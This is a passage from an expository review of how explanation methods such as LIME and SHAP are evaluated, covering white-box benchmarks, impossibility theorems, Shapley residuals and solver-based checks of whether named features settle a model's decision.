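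Their most useful result for the map rule is that a method can reproduce a model's outputs well and still misstate what produced them. They ranked the explanation methods by how closely each method's contributions added up to the model's output, and again by how accurate the contributions were. The correlation between the two rankings was perfect for the Compas network but only 0.2 for the FICO curve model.

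### Different answer keys, different winners

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, got a very different result for SHAP. They explained logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 datasets. In both kinds of classifier, the log odds of the predicted probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), is a sum with one term per feature, although p itself is not. In logistic regression, each term is the feature's weight times its value. They took these terms as the true importances and measured how closely each method's ranking of the features by size of importance matched the true ranking, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

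The average was 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP with logistic regression, and 0.55 and 0.40 with naive Bayes. Scores were far lower on some datasets, such as the insurance data, where SHAP averaged −0.30 for logistic regression. A third method, local permutation importance, scored higher than both. It replaces one feature's value with other people's values and averages the change in the output.

The results for logistic regression also depended on how the researchers had rescaled the numerical features before training:

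| Rescaling | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Lowest value 0, highest value 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Based on the median and quartiles | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

It is odd that rescaling should determine which explanation method is best, since it barely affected the classifiers' accuracy. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had no firm explanation, but rescaling also changes the correct answers against which the explanations are scored. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log odds for each year of age. For a 40-year-old applicant, age contributes 4, which is more than the 3 that income contributes. If the bank counts years since 18 instead, age contributes 2.2 and the model's constant rises by 1.8. Every prediction stays the same, but income is now the most important feature.

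Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues anticipate the objection that infinitely many sums give the same total, and reply that the model uses only theirs. This is true once the zero point of every feature is fixed, but the choice of zero point is often arbitrary.

They were also puzzled that permutation importance did so well. On a sum of separate terms, its formula gives the same values as exact marginal SHAP with the signs reversed, and their comparison ignored signs. Exact SHAP values with the training data as background would therefore also have scored 0.55 in the first row. SHAP's lower score there comes from approximation or a different background. Carmichael and Scheirer would give the same exact SHAP values a perfect score, because their definition of importance adjusts for the background average.

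Earlier benchmarks defined true importance in still other ways. In 2021 the computer scientist Riccardo Guidotti published one for formulas that act as classifiers. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) writes in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that, for tables of numbers, this benchmark finds the point on the decision boundary closest to the explained case and takes the formula's slopes there as the true importances. Carmichael and Scheirer object that a feature can have a negative slope and a positive contribution, as age does for the 30-year-old above. Their own conversion of LIME's slopes has the same problem.

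Some benchmarks generate data by a known rule, train a model on it, and check explanations against the rule, but the model may not have learned that rule. *OpenXAI* (2022), a public collection of datasets and tests, gives the example of labels that depend only on features A and B. A model trained on those labels may rely on C and D instead, and an explanation that correctly names C and D would then be marked wrong. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the *blame problem*, because a poor score could be due to either the explanation or the model. *OpenXAI* also checks explanations against the weights of logistic regressions. Akhavan Rahnama objects that these weights are the same for every case, while a local explanation should depend on the case.

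Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoided the blame problem by deriving the ground truth from the trained model. They changed one component of an input and measured how much the output moved. For images, they used bird silhouettes with removable parts such as wings and beaks. They also trained the model on incomplete birds, so that a bird with a missing wing would resemble its training data. For time series, they converted the outlines of the same birds. For tables, they lowered one feature by a hundredth of its range.

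The table gives the overlap between true and estimated importance, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | LIME | SHAP | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with three features | 0.560 | 0.601 | 0.980 (gradient) |
| Time series | 0.442 | 0.007 | 0.522 (RISE, which masks random stretches) |
| Bird silhouettes | 0.293 | 0.342 | 0.380 (two gradient-based methods) |

The gradient method's success on the table is unsurprising, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature and the answer key records the effect of a very small one. LIME and SHAP were set to replace features with zero, so they measured the effect of a different change. SHAP's much worse performance on time series probably has more to do with the set-up, which treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

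On the silhouettes, LIME ranked last of the six methods on overlap but first at separating relevant from irrelevant areas, scoring 0.932 on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP worked with image segments that separate the bird from the background. Both methods got credit for finding the bird, even when they picked the wrong part of it.

Changing one component at a time can also miss features the model uses. The second lender's applicant could lose either high income or low debt and still get the loan, so neither feature has any importance by this definition. SHAP gives each of them ½ because it divides responsibility for the approval between them instead of measuring the effect of a single change.

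A better experiment won't settle these disputes, because they are about what importance means. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small test models, defines the true importances relative to a baseline input, partly because SHAP and many other methods do. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see it as an advantage that their tests on tabular data need no baseline. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) requires importance to be based on cases from the real data distribution. LIME doesn't meet that definition because it fits its surrogate to artificial cases, and SHAP's usual approximation doesn't because it mixes values from different cases. LIME and SHAP also estimate different quantities, because they weight the perturbations differently.

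### From simple models to complex ones

People use LIME and SHAP on models they can't read, so an explanation method's good score on a readable model may not mean much. Akhavan Rahnama, who prefers readable models to every other kind of test, concedes this. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had replied in 2021 that the test is a sanity check, because a method that fails on an easy task is very unlikely to succeed on a hard one. Carmichael and Scheirer make the same argument in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), where they answer the title question with a nuanced "no". Typical neural networks contain more interactions than their test models did, so they expect methods that struggled on the test models to do no better on such networks.

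The argument gives more support for rejecting bad methods than for trusting good ones. Even the case for rejection depends on testers being able to tell which models are easier to explain. In Carmichael and Scheirer's own results, LIME's error was several times higher for the curve models than for the additive networks, although a set of curves is much easier for a person to read. The strength of the evidence from a failure on a readable model also depends on the quality of the answer key. For example, LIME's low score under min–max rescaling is weak evidence that LIME would fail on a large network.

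### Scoring explanations without an answer key

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose evaluating explanations without using true importances. They argue that an explanation's score should depend on the case and the model, but not on how the model treats artificial inputs unlike the real data. Comparisons with fixed weights often violate the first two conditions. For example, if a tester checks only the order of two features, a model with weights 0.99 and 0.01 has the same answer key as one with weights 0.99 and 0.98. This criticism doesn't apply to answer keys computed separately for each case, such as Carmichael and Scheirer's.

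Their alternative, AXE, treats an explanation as good if the features it ranks highest are enough to predict the model's decision:

1. Take the n features with the largest importance, ignoring signs.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision on the explained case from its decisions on those k cases.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

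A method's score is the share of correct predictions across the dataset. Rawal and colleagues used four features and five similar cases to score explanations for one person whom a neural network classified as diabetic. SHAP's explanation scored 1.0 and LIME's scored 0.6.

One test of AXE, a score for explanations, used ten classifiers that decided by race or gender but had been rigged to hide this from LIME or SHAP. For each classifier, AXE scored accurate explanations that named the protected attribute and misleading ones that named a decoy. The accurate explanations scored higher every time, between 0.96 and 1.00, against 0.68 to 0.77 for the misleading ones. Two older scores, computed by perturbing the features an explanation ranks as important or unimportant, passed this test in seven and three of the ten cases.

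This was close to an ideal case for AXE, because each classifier relied on a single feature and Rawal and colleagues set n to 1. With real models, nobody knows the right n in advance. Rawal and colleagues suggest averaging over all values of n, and they found that different values of k gave broadly similar results. AXE as published covers only yes-or-no decisions on tabular data. It ignores signs, so it would miss the kind of error that Carmichael and Scheirer found in LIME's worst explanation. AXE also has the base-rate problem, since explanations on crime data that named neither the protected attribute nor a decoy still scored about 0.79.

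A more basic limit is that a feature can predict a model's decisions without affecting them. In the bank where income and district are correlated, the model uses only income. But the people most similar in district are also similar in income, so AXE scores an explanation that names district as high as one that names income. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also judges LIME and SHAP by prediction. It averages each feature's attributions at different values of the feature to get a curve, then uses the curves to predict new cases. In the same bank, a curve for district could predict the model's decisions as well as a curve for income.

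## Mathematical limits on how well an additive explanation can match

A LIME or SHAP surrogate can fall short of a perfect match for three reasons:

- *The form of the surrogate.* It has one number per feature, and a sum of separate contributions can't express an interaction.
- *The choice of neighbourhood.* The surrogate that fits best on one set of inputs may fit badly on another.
- *Sampling error.* The software usually estimates the surrogate from a random selection of copies.

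More computation reduces only the sampling error. A model with two yes-or-no features needs no sampling, so any mismatch must come from the explanation's additive form or the choice of neighbourhood.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the rule "one or the other, but not both". A model that follows it outputs 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), and 0 for (0,0) and (1,1). Both features matter for every input, because changing either one flips the output.

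SHAP's explanation of (1,1) against the reference (0,0) gives both features zero. Adding feature 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after feature 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its average contribution is zero. By symmetry, feature 2 also gets zero. SHAP's surrogate is therefore the constant 0, which has local accuracy because it matches the output for (1,1), but is wrong for (1,0) and (0,1).

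*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) shows how an additive explanation could hide discrimination. In its hypothetical university, one department admits only men and the other admits only people who are not men. Gender affects every decision. Yet if applicants are evenly split by gender and by department, SHAP can assign zero to both features when explaining a rejection.

A least-squares fit does little better. With equal weights, each feature's coefficient is 0 because the outputs average ½ whether that feature is on or off. The best linear fit is therefore the constant ½, which has an R² of 0, compared with −1 for SHAP's constant 0.

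Comparing labels instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. Every linear surrogate g satisfies

g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(1,0) + g(0,1)

because each side contains the intercept twice and each coefficient once. To get all four labels right, both scores on the right would have to be above the cut-off and both on the left below it, so the two sides could not be equal. Three correct labels are possible. For example, z₁ + z₂ with a cut-off of ½ is wrong only for (1,1).

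The same equation sets a minimum for the errors in the scores. The model's outputs add up to 0 on the left and 2 on the right, whereas a linear surrogate's outputs have the same sum on both sides. The sizes of the surrogate's four errors must therefore add up to at least 2. The table shows how different surrogates distribute these errors.

| Surrogate for exclusive-or | Error at (1,1) | Error at (1,0) | Error at (0,1) | Error at (0,0) | Total |
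|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| LIME-style, equal weights: ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 2 |
| LIME-style, weight halves per change: 8/9 − ⅓z₁ − ⅓z₂ | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 8/9 | 2 |
| LIME-style, very narrow width: 2 − z₁ − z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The neighbourhood determines where the errors fall, but no neighbourhood brings their total below 2. The choice of neighbourhood also changes the explanation. With equal weights, neither feature seems to matter, but with a very narrow width, each seems to lower the output by 1. The same is true of the loan model, except that the minimum is 1, and the errors of every surrogate fitted to it above add up to exactly 1.

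### When a perfect match is possible

The surrogate can match perfectly if the black box is a sum with one term per switch. Turning a feature on then changes the output by the same amount regardless of which other features are on, so SHAP finds the same contribution whatever order the features are turned on in. LIME's regression recovers the same numbers if it has no penalty, can use every feature, and has enough different copies.

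An additive explanation can match a black box exactly only if the black box is additive on the scale the explanation uses. Suppose a logistic regression has log odds of −3 + 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are each 0 or 1. A linear surrogate can match the log odds exactly, but it can't match the probabilities, which are about 0.05, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.73. The first and last add up to 0.78 and the middle two to 0.54. A linear surrogate would make these two sums equal, so its absolute errors must total at least 0.24.

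How well an explanation matches the model also depends on the surrogate's inputs. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) propose a sanity check: an explanation method should return the black box itself if the black box is as simple as the surrogate. They trained a linear regression to predict life expectancy from 20 numerical features of a country and explained 100 of its predictions. LIME and Kernel SHAP returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value, rather than the weight itself, because switching a feature off meant setting it to zero.

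These numbers are correct as contributions relative to zero, but a 40-year-old's age contribution is 40 times too large if read as the effect of one more year. Han and colleagues recommend LIME or Kernel SHAP for truly binary features, and methods that add small amounts of noise to the input for numerical ones.

On/off copies can also miss a numerical feature's effect entirely. Han and colleagues use the example of a model that adds up sine waves. If a feature's value falls where its wave crosses zero, setting the feature to zero leaves the output unchanged, so no number of on/off copies would reveal that the output rises and falls between those two values.

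### No surrogate fits best in every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues show that LIME, Kernel SHAP and six other methods all fit a simple model to approximate the black box on some distribution of inputs, and differ only in the distribution and in how they measure error. Han and colleagues use this to derive a *no free lunch theorem*, named after optimisation results showing that no single algorithm is best for every problem.

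The theorem needs a measure of how far the black box is from the whole family of allowed surrogates. For each surrogate, find its largest error on any input. The smallest of these largest errors is the distance d. For exclusive-or, the constant ½ is never off by more than ½, and no linear surrogate can do better, because four errors that add up to 2 can't all be below ½. (With squared errors, d is ¼.)

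However well a surrogate fits in one neighbourhood, the theorem guarantees that its largest error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. By the definition of d, every surrogate has an error of at least d on some input, so any neighbourhood that includes this input meets the condition. The theorem requires only that the error measure be zero exactly when the two outputs agree. If the black box belongs to the family of surrogates, d is zero and the theorem places no limit on how well a surrogate can fit.

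This is a good reason to ask which neighbourhood an explanation is for, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is bad. The input with the large error may be one nobody will ever encounter. The theorem also concerns the largest error, so the average error could still be small.

Han and colleagues' experiments show that a tester can determine which explanation method scores best by choosing how to perturb the inputs. They explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy, changed the features that each explanation ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed. If the ranking is good, the output should change little. LIME and Kernel SHAP were among the best methods when the features were set to zero, but two methods based on the slope of the network's output did best when random noise was added instead.

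Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, dispute the description of SHAP as a local approximation. Exact Shapley values depend on x's feature values but not on how the model behaves near x. The disagreement is largely about the word "local", because Han and colleagues' neighbourhood for Kernel SHAP includes copies that have little in common with x.

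### What LIME's coefficients converge to

As the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values, but these values can still be misleading. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg calculated them for the version of LIME used on tabular data.

This version divides each numerical feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. It draws new inputs from all the bins, and the switch for a feature is 1 if the new value falls into the same bin as the original. For the proof, Garreau and von Luxburg assumed that the black box is linear, that the new inputs follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every feature, and that the regression has no penalty. For a feature with slope aⱼ in the black box, their formula is equivalent to

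coefficient = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the bin − average of xⱼ outside the bin)

where inputs near x count for more in both averages.

The proof starts from the weighted least squares equations, in which every quantity is an average over the samples. As the number of samples grows, these averages approach their expected values. Garreau and von Luxburg computed the expected values exactly, which the normal distribution makes possible, and then solved the equations.

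LIME correctly gives a coefficient of zero to features that the model ignores, because their slope is zero. But it can also give zero to a feature that the model uses, if the feature's weighted average is the same inside and outside the bin. Suppose an applicant is 38 and the bin covers ages 30 to 40. If the weighted copies average 35 both inside and outside the bin, LIME gives age a coefficient of zero, however steeply the model's output rises with age.

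Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight features that it doesn't use. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient disappeared while the first feature's remained. This happened because the two averages for the second feature coincide at that width, given that input's position in its bin, not simply because the width was too narrow for LIME to work. They conclude that people shouldn't read much into the size of LIME's coefficients.

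They also show that the surrogate generally misses the black box's output for x, even though the black box is linear. The surrogate treats all values inside a bin alike, but the black box's output changes within the bin. The black box is a sum of separate feature contributions, but not a sum of contributions from the switches that LIME uses.

The analysis measures distance between the original inputs, while LIME's software by default measures it between the switches, so the exact widths at which features vanish may not apply to the software. Other papers derive limits for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives formulas for the coefficients of words. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, the coefficient of an image patch resembles the sum of its pixels' *integrated gradients*, which are based on the model's slopes along a path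 from a reference image to the original.

### What more samples can fix

In Garreau and von Luxburg's setting, the gap between LIME's estimated coefficients and their limits shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the gap takes four times as many samples. But if the limit for an important feature is zero, extra samples only bring its coefficient closer to zero.

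The number of features makes a large difference. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's estimate will probably be close to its limit if the number of samples exceeds a bound that grows with

d⁵ · 2⁴ᵈ · e^(4/σ²)

where d is the number of features and σ is the width. Each additional feature multiplies the bound by more than 16. Narrowing the width from 1 to ½ multiplies it by about 160,000. A smaller neighbourhood can therefore improve the fit near x and make it much harder to estimate. The bound is a sufficient number of samples, so LIME may often manage with far fewer.

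SHAP has the same kind of error unless the software can compute the values exactly, as it can for tree models. Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP has all the guaranteed properties of Shapley values only in the limit of infinite samples. With a finite number of samples, random variation can break consistency, so a feature's estimated credit may fall after a change to the model that should have raised it.

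Retraining the black box can also change an explanation, even without sampling error. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that SHAP's top feature changed between retrained models in 68% of 77 public datasets. In one example, income was the top feature in about half of 20 retrained models, and the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the top feature in the rest. The paper proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. It does not attribute the disagreement to a fault in SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values for each model, so more samples would not remove it.

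### Shapley residuals as a measure of what SHAP leaves out

Kumar and colleagues devised a way to measure how much of a feature's effect SHAP's sum can't express. They treat each setting of the switches as a corner of a cube, or of a square if there are two features. Each edge joins two corners that differ in one switch and is labelled with the change in output when that feature goes from off to on. In exclusive-or, feature 1 has two edges, labelled +1 and −1.

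The calculation for one feature has three steps:

1. Keep the labels on that feature's edges and set all other labels to zero.
2. Find the numbers for the corners whose differences along the edges come closest to these labels, by least squares.
3. Subtract those differences from the labels. What remains is the feature's *Shapley residual*, a list with one number per edge.

The same calculation gives the Shapley value, which is the difference between the numbers at the all-on and all-off corners in step 2. For feature 1 of exclusive-or, the best numbers for (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are 0, ½, ½ and 0, so the Shapley value is 0. The residual's size is ½ on all four edges. For either feature of the loan model, the residual's size is ¼ on every edge.

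The residuals of all the features are zero exactly when the black box is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. If a feature always changes the output by the same amount, its labels can be reproduced by corner numbers that rise by that amount along its edges and stay the same along all others, so its residual is zero. Conversely, if some corner numbers reproduce a feature's labels, they can't change along the other features' edges, because the labels there are zero. The corner numbers therefore depend only on that feature, so its effect is constant.

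Residuals can distinguish models that have identical SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point (1,1,1), using independent, zero-mean background features. SHAP gives every feature a value of 1 in both models, but raising x₂ by 1 adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's. The first model's residuals are all zero. In the second model, x₂ and x₃ each have a nonzero residual, but the residual for the pair is zero, which shows that they interact only with each other.

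Kumar and colleagues found a similar case on real data. A small decision tree used the hour and the light level to predict whether an office was occupied. At hour 10 with a light reading of 320, it gave a probability of 0.01. Adding the light level raises the average prediction from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour is known. These changes of +0.16 and −0.24 average −0.04, so the light level looks almost irrelevant even though it has two large, opposite effects.

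The tree example uses marginal SHAP values. With conditional values, correlations in the data can also produce a residual. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the model is the sum x₁ + 3x₂, yet the residuals grow in proportion to the correlation between the two features.

Calculating the residuals requires the output for every combination of features, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. A large residual is a sign that a SHAP value should not be read as the effect of one feature acting alone. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether people can use this information to make better decisions.

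### Adding interactions until the match is exact

Instead of measuring the missing interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg add them to the explanation. Any function of on/off switches equals a sum that has a term for every group of features:

b(z) = f₀ + Σ fᵢzᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

The term for a pair is whatever the pair adds beyond its members' separate effects. In exclusive-or, each feature alone adds 1, but both together add 0, so the pair's term is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. SHAP assigns values only to single features, so it divides this term equally between the two. In general, a feature's Shapley value is its own term plus half the term of every pair that includes it, a third of the term of every triple that includes it, and so on.

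| Model | Exact sum | SHAP value of each feature at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan model (both conditions needed) | z₁z₂ | 0 + ½ = ½ |
| Second lender (either condition is enough) | z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ | 1 − ½ = ½ |
| Exclusive-or | z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Adding the pair's term to the explanation would distinguish the two lenders, which SHAP's totals can't do.

Bordt and von Luxburg define *n-Shapley values*, which have a term for every group of up to n features. With n = 1, these are ordinary Shapley values. With n equal to the total number of features, they give the complete sum. By the recovery theorem, for any n, n-Shapley values exactly reproduce a black box that is a sum of functions that each use at most n features. This requires marginal values, or conditional values with statistically independent features.

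The proof has two parts. First, averaging over background data doesn't create larger interactions, so if each part of the model uses at most n features, the terms for all larger groups are zero. Second, Bordt and von Luxburg show that n-Shapley values differ from the exact terms only by shares of the terms for groups larger than n. Since those larger terms are zero, the n-Shapley values equal the exact terms.

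For n = 1, the theorem covers *generalized additive models*, which add up one curve of any shape per feature. Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a model on data about travel to work and found that Kernel SHAP's values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

Adding interactions between features makes an explanation much longer. For 30 features, SHAP returns 30 values. Adding a term for every pair brings the total to 465, adding every group of three brings it to 4,525, and including groups of every size brings it to more than a billion. Bordt and von Luxburg's software evaluates every combination, so it can handle only a small number of features.

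Interactions among larger groups of features are also harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboards, functions in which a chosen number of features matter only in combination. With up to a million samples, they could measure an interaction of three features precisely, but they could only detect an interaction of seven, not measure it precisely. With too few samples, spurious interactions appeared among smaller groups. Adding terms therefore removes the error due to the surrogate's form but increases the sampling error.

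Models vary widely in how many terms they need. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of classifier on four datasets and found that a random forest trained to predict income relied on very large interactions. A classifier that labels each case by its most similar training examples also had very large interactions, yet it was often less accurate than an additive model with none. This similarity-based method can be described in a sentence, so a model that needs a long sum can still be easy to explain in another way.

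### What exact SHAP values can't reveal

People often use SHAP values to guess how a model's output would change if a feature changed slightly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such guesses may be no better than chance, even if the SHAP values are exact. This result applies to inputs near x, whereas Han and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the explanation matches the model poorly in some neighbourhood, without saying that it is the one around x.

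The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, which is another name for local accuracy, with the background average as the base value. It is also *linear*: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets what it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties.
- Some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that follow any chosen pattern near x and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

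Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as income increases, and applies a rule to the SHAP value, such as "positive means rising". The theorem shows that, for any such rule, the lowest chance of being right about a rising model and the lowest chance of being right about a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near x but have the same SHAP value. For example, if a model's only feature is income, and it outputs 0.6 for the applicant and 0.4 on average over the background, completeness forces a SHAP value of 0.2. One such model's output can rise with income near the applicant's value while another's falls, as long as each model's outputs elsewhere keep the average at 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any local pattern with any SHAP value. Two models can also be identical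 near x but have very different SHAP values.

Even for a simple formula, the SHAP value can have the opposite sign from the slope. At x = 1, the output of x² − x is 0 and the slope is 1. If the background values are −0.8 and 0.8, equally common, the average output is 0.64, so the SHAP value at x = 1 is −0.64. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the family axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, and proved that under suitable background data, the SHAP value has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these models.

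They then tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each explained case, they moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and checked whether SHAP had correctly indicated either the direction of the effect or whether the feature mattered. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and slope-based methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. This version of LIME added small amounts of noise to the features instead of using bins or switches, so its better results may not apply to the usual LIME software.

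Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering specific questions by querying the model directly. A user can test whether a feature matters by changing it several times and looking at the output. This works if there is a known limit on how steep the model can be. If that limit is 1 and moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by more than 0.01, then according to their formula, five random queries would detect the effect 92% of the time. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

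This doesn't mean that SHAP miscalculates. As Bordt and von Luxburg had pointed out, Shapley values are unrelated to the slope at x. They compare a prediction with the background rather than measure the effect of a small change. SHAP also can't avoid the problem by dropping the background. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that contributions can't always add up to the prediction without a base value. If a model always outputs 0.3, no feature has any effect, so all the contributions must be zero and can't add up to 0.3.

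*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that explanations with one number per feature can fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires a rich class of models. It also proves a positive result for explanations that assign scores to groups of features. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, which overlooks their proposal to query the model.

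*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extended these results in its November 2026 version. It defines an explanation as *informative* if, for a random sample of other inputs, the explanation can rule out some pattern of predictions that the original prediction had left open. SHAP is never informative if the black box could be a decision tree of any depth, but it becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the depth.

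The proof relies on the fact that marginal SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. If the features are continuous, a random new person almost certainly shares none. A deep enough tree can therefore have any output in a tiny region around that person, with its other outputs adjusted to keep the SHAP values the same. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K different outputs, so once they all appear in a sample, such adjustments are no longer possible. For trees of unlimited depth, any finite number of SHAP explanations is as uninformative as one.

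The result holds even for an additive model whose curves are deep trees. This is consistent with Bordt and von Luxburg's finding that SHAP recovers additive models exactly, because SHAP gives the height of each curve, relative to its average, at x's own feature values. If the curves can jump anywhere, we can't infer anything from those heights about a person with different values. Repeating the explanation for many people shows more of each curve, but it can't rule out a jump between two people's values.

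Günther and colleagues still consider such explanations useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest also giving people information about the model's complexity or stability. Their definition of an informative explanation is demanding because it counts only what the explanation rules out with certainty. They leave probable conclusions to future work. The definition also doesn't measure how much an informative explanation reveals. Knowing that a tree has a depth of at most 20 makes SHAP informative by their definition, but such a tree can have more than a million different outputs, so a rejected applicant may still learn almost nothing from the explanation.

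## Checking whether the features named as important settle the decision

An applicant told that high debt led to a refusal may want to know whether the debt was enough, whatever else was on the form. The elimination rule comes close to testing this, because it requires the decision to stay the same when a tester removes any of the supposedly irrelevant features. Sullivan knew of no experiment that matched the rule, but researchers in formal verification, which uses logic to prove that software and hardware work as intended, had come close five years earlier.

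Their test starts from the features that the explanation names. The tester fixes those at the applicant's values and lets all the others vary. A *solver*, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, then looks for an input with the same named values but a different decision. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the named features settle the decision:

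for every input x′ that has the same values as x on the features in S, b(x′) = b(x)

A set of features S that meets this condition is *sufficient*. If dropping any one feature would break the condition, S is an *abductive explanation*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to facts that would explain it.

In the loan model, the approval of applicant (1,1) has one abductive explanation, which is high income together with low debt. The second lender accepts either, so the same applicant's approval has two abductive explanations there, high income alone and low debt alone. SHAP gives each feature ½ for this applicant at both lenders. The loan model refuses applicant (1,0), who has high income and high debt, and the only abductive explanation for the refusal is the high debt.

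To find an abductive explanation, a program can start with all the features and try dropping each in turn, leaving it out if the solver confirms that the remaining features still guarantee the decision. This is very close to Strevens's procedure for finding difference-makers. It also fixes a weakness in the elimination rule, which any explanation can satisfy by naming every feature.

### What it means to remove a feature

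A tester who removes a feature needs a rule for what to put in its place. They can substitute a fixed value, average over values from the data, or try every possible value.

SHAP's own convention can make an important feature look removable. For a linear model with slope βᵢ for feature i, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the SHAP value as

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

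where μᵢ is the feature's average, so an average income gets zero. If the tester removes income by substituting the average, the score doesn't change and the explanation passes. If the tester substitutes the lowest income in the data, an approval may turn into a refusal.

The solver tries every permitted replacement value, so the tester doesn't have to choose which to use. One search also covers every combination of removed features, because the solver considers keeping each feature at its original value. An explanation that passes the solver's test will also pass elimination with any permitted replacement values, but passing elimination with particular values doesn't guarantee passing the solver's test.

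This thoroughness has two drawbacks. The tester must give the solver the model's complete formula, although LIME and SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. The solver also checks inputs that could never occur.

### The pit viper and the toad

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied the test to boosted trees, which are collections of small decision trees. Each tree adds to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The researchers turned every path through every tree into a logical condition, such as "if the animal has a tail, this tree contributes −0.0547", and added an equation for each class's total. The solver can then check all possible inputs without running the model on each one.

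The paper's worked example uses a model that sorts animals into seven classes, with one single-question tree per class. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor, a later method by LIME's creators that produces if-then rules, explained this classification with four features: hair, milk, teeth and fins. But a toad in the same dataset has the same values for all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian.

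The solver's explanation has six features: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. It leaves out venom, although venom is the only feature that the reptile tree tests. With the six features fixed, every other class scores below −0.053, while reptile scores at least −0.0445 even for an animal without venom. The tail is necessary because an animal without one scores 0.0079 for amphibian, which is higher than the reptile score for an animal without venom.

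An equally valid explanation names venom instead of the tail. A venomous animal scores 0.0290 as a reptile, more than the amphibian tree can contribute. An explanation that omits the tail can therefore still be correct, and a tester who compared it with a single "correct" list would mark it down unfairly. The solver's test avoids this by checking whether the named features are sufficient to settle the decision.

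### How often LIME's features settled the decision

Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five public datasets, with 50 trees per class, and checked an explanation for every distinct case. They called an explanation *optimistic* if the solver found a counterexample, which means the named features don't settle the decision. They called it *pessimistic* if the features settle the decision but at least one is unnecessary, and *realistic* if the features settle it and all of them are necessary.

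| Dataset | Cases | LIME optimistic | LIME pessimistic | LIME realistic | Anchor optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% |
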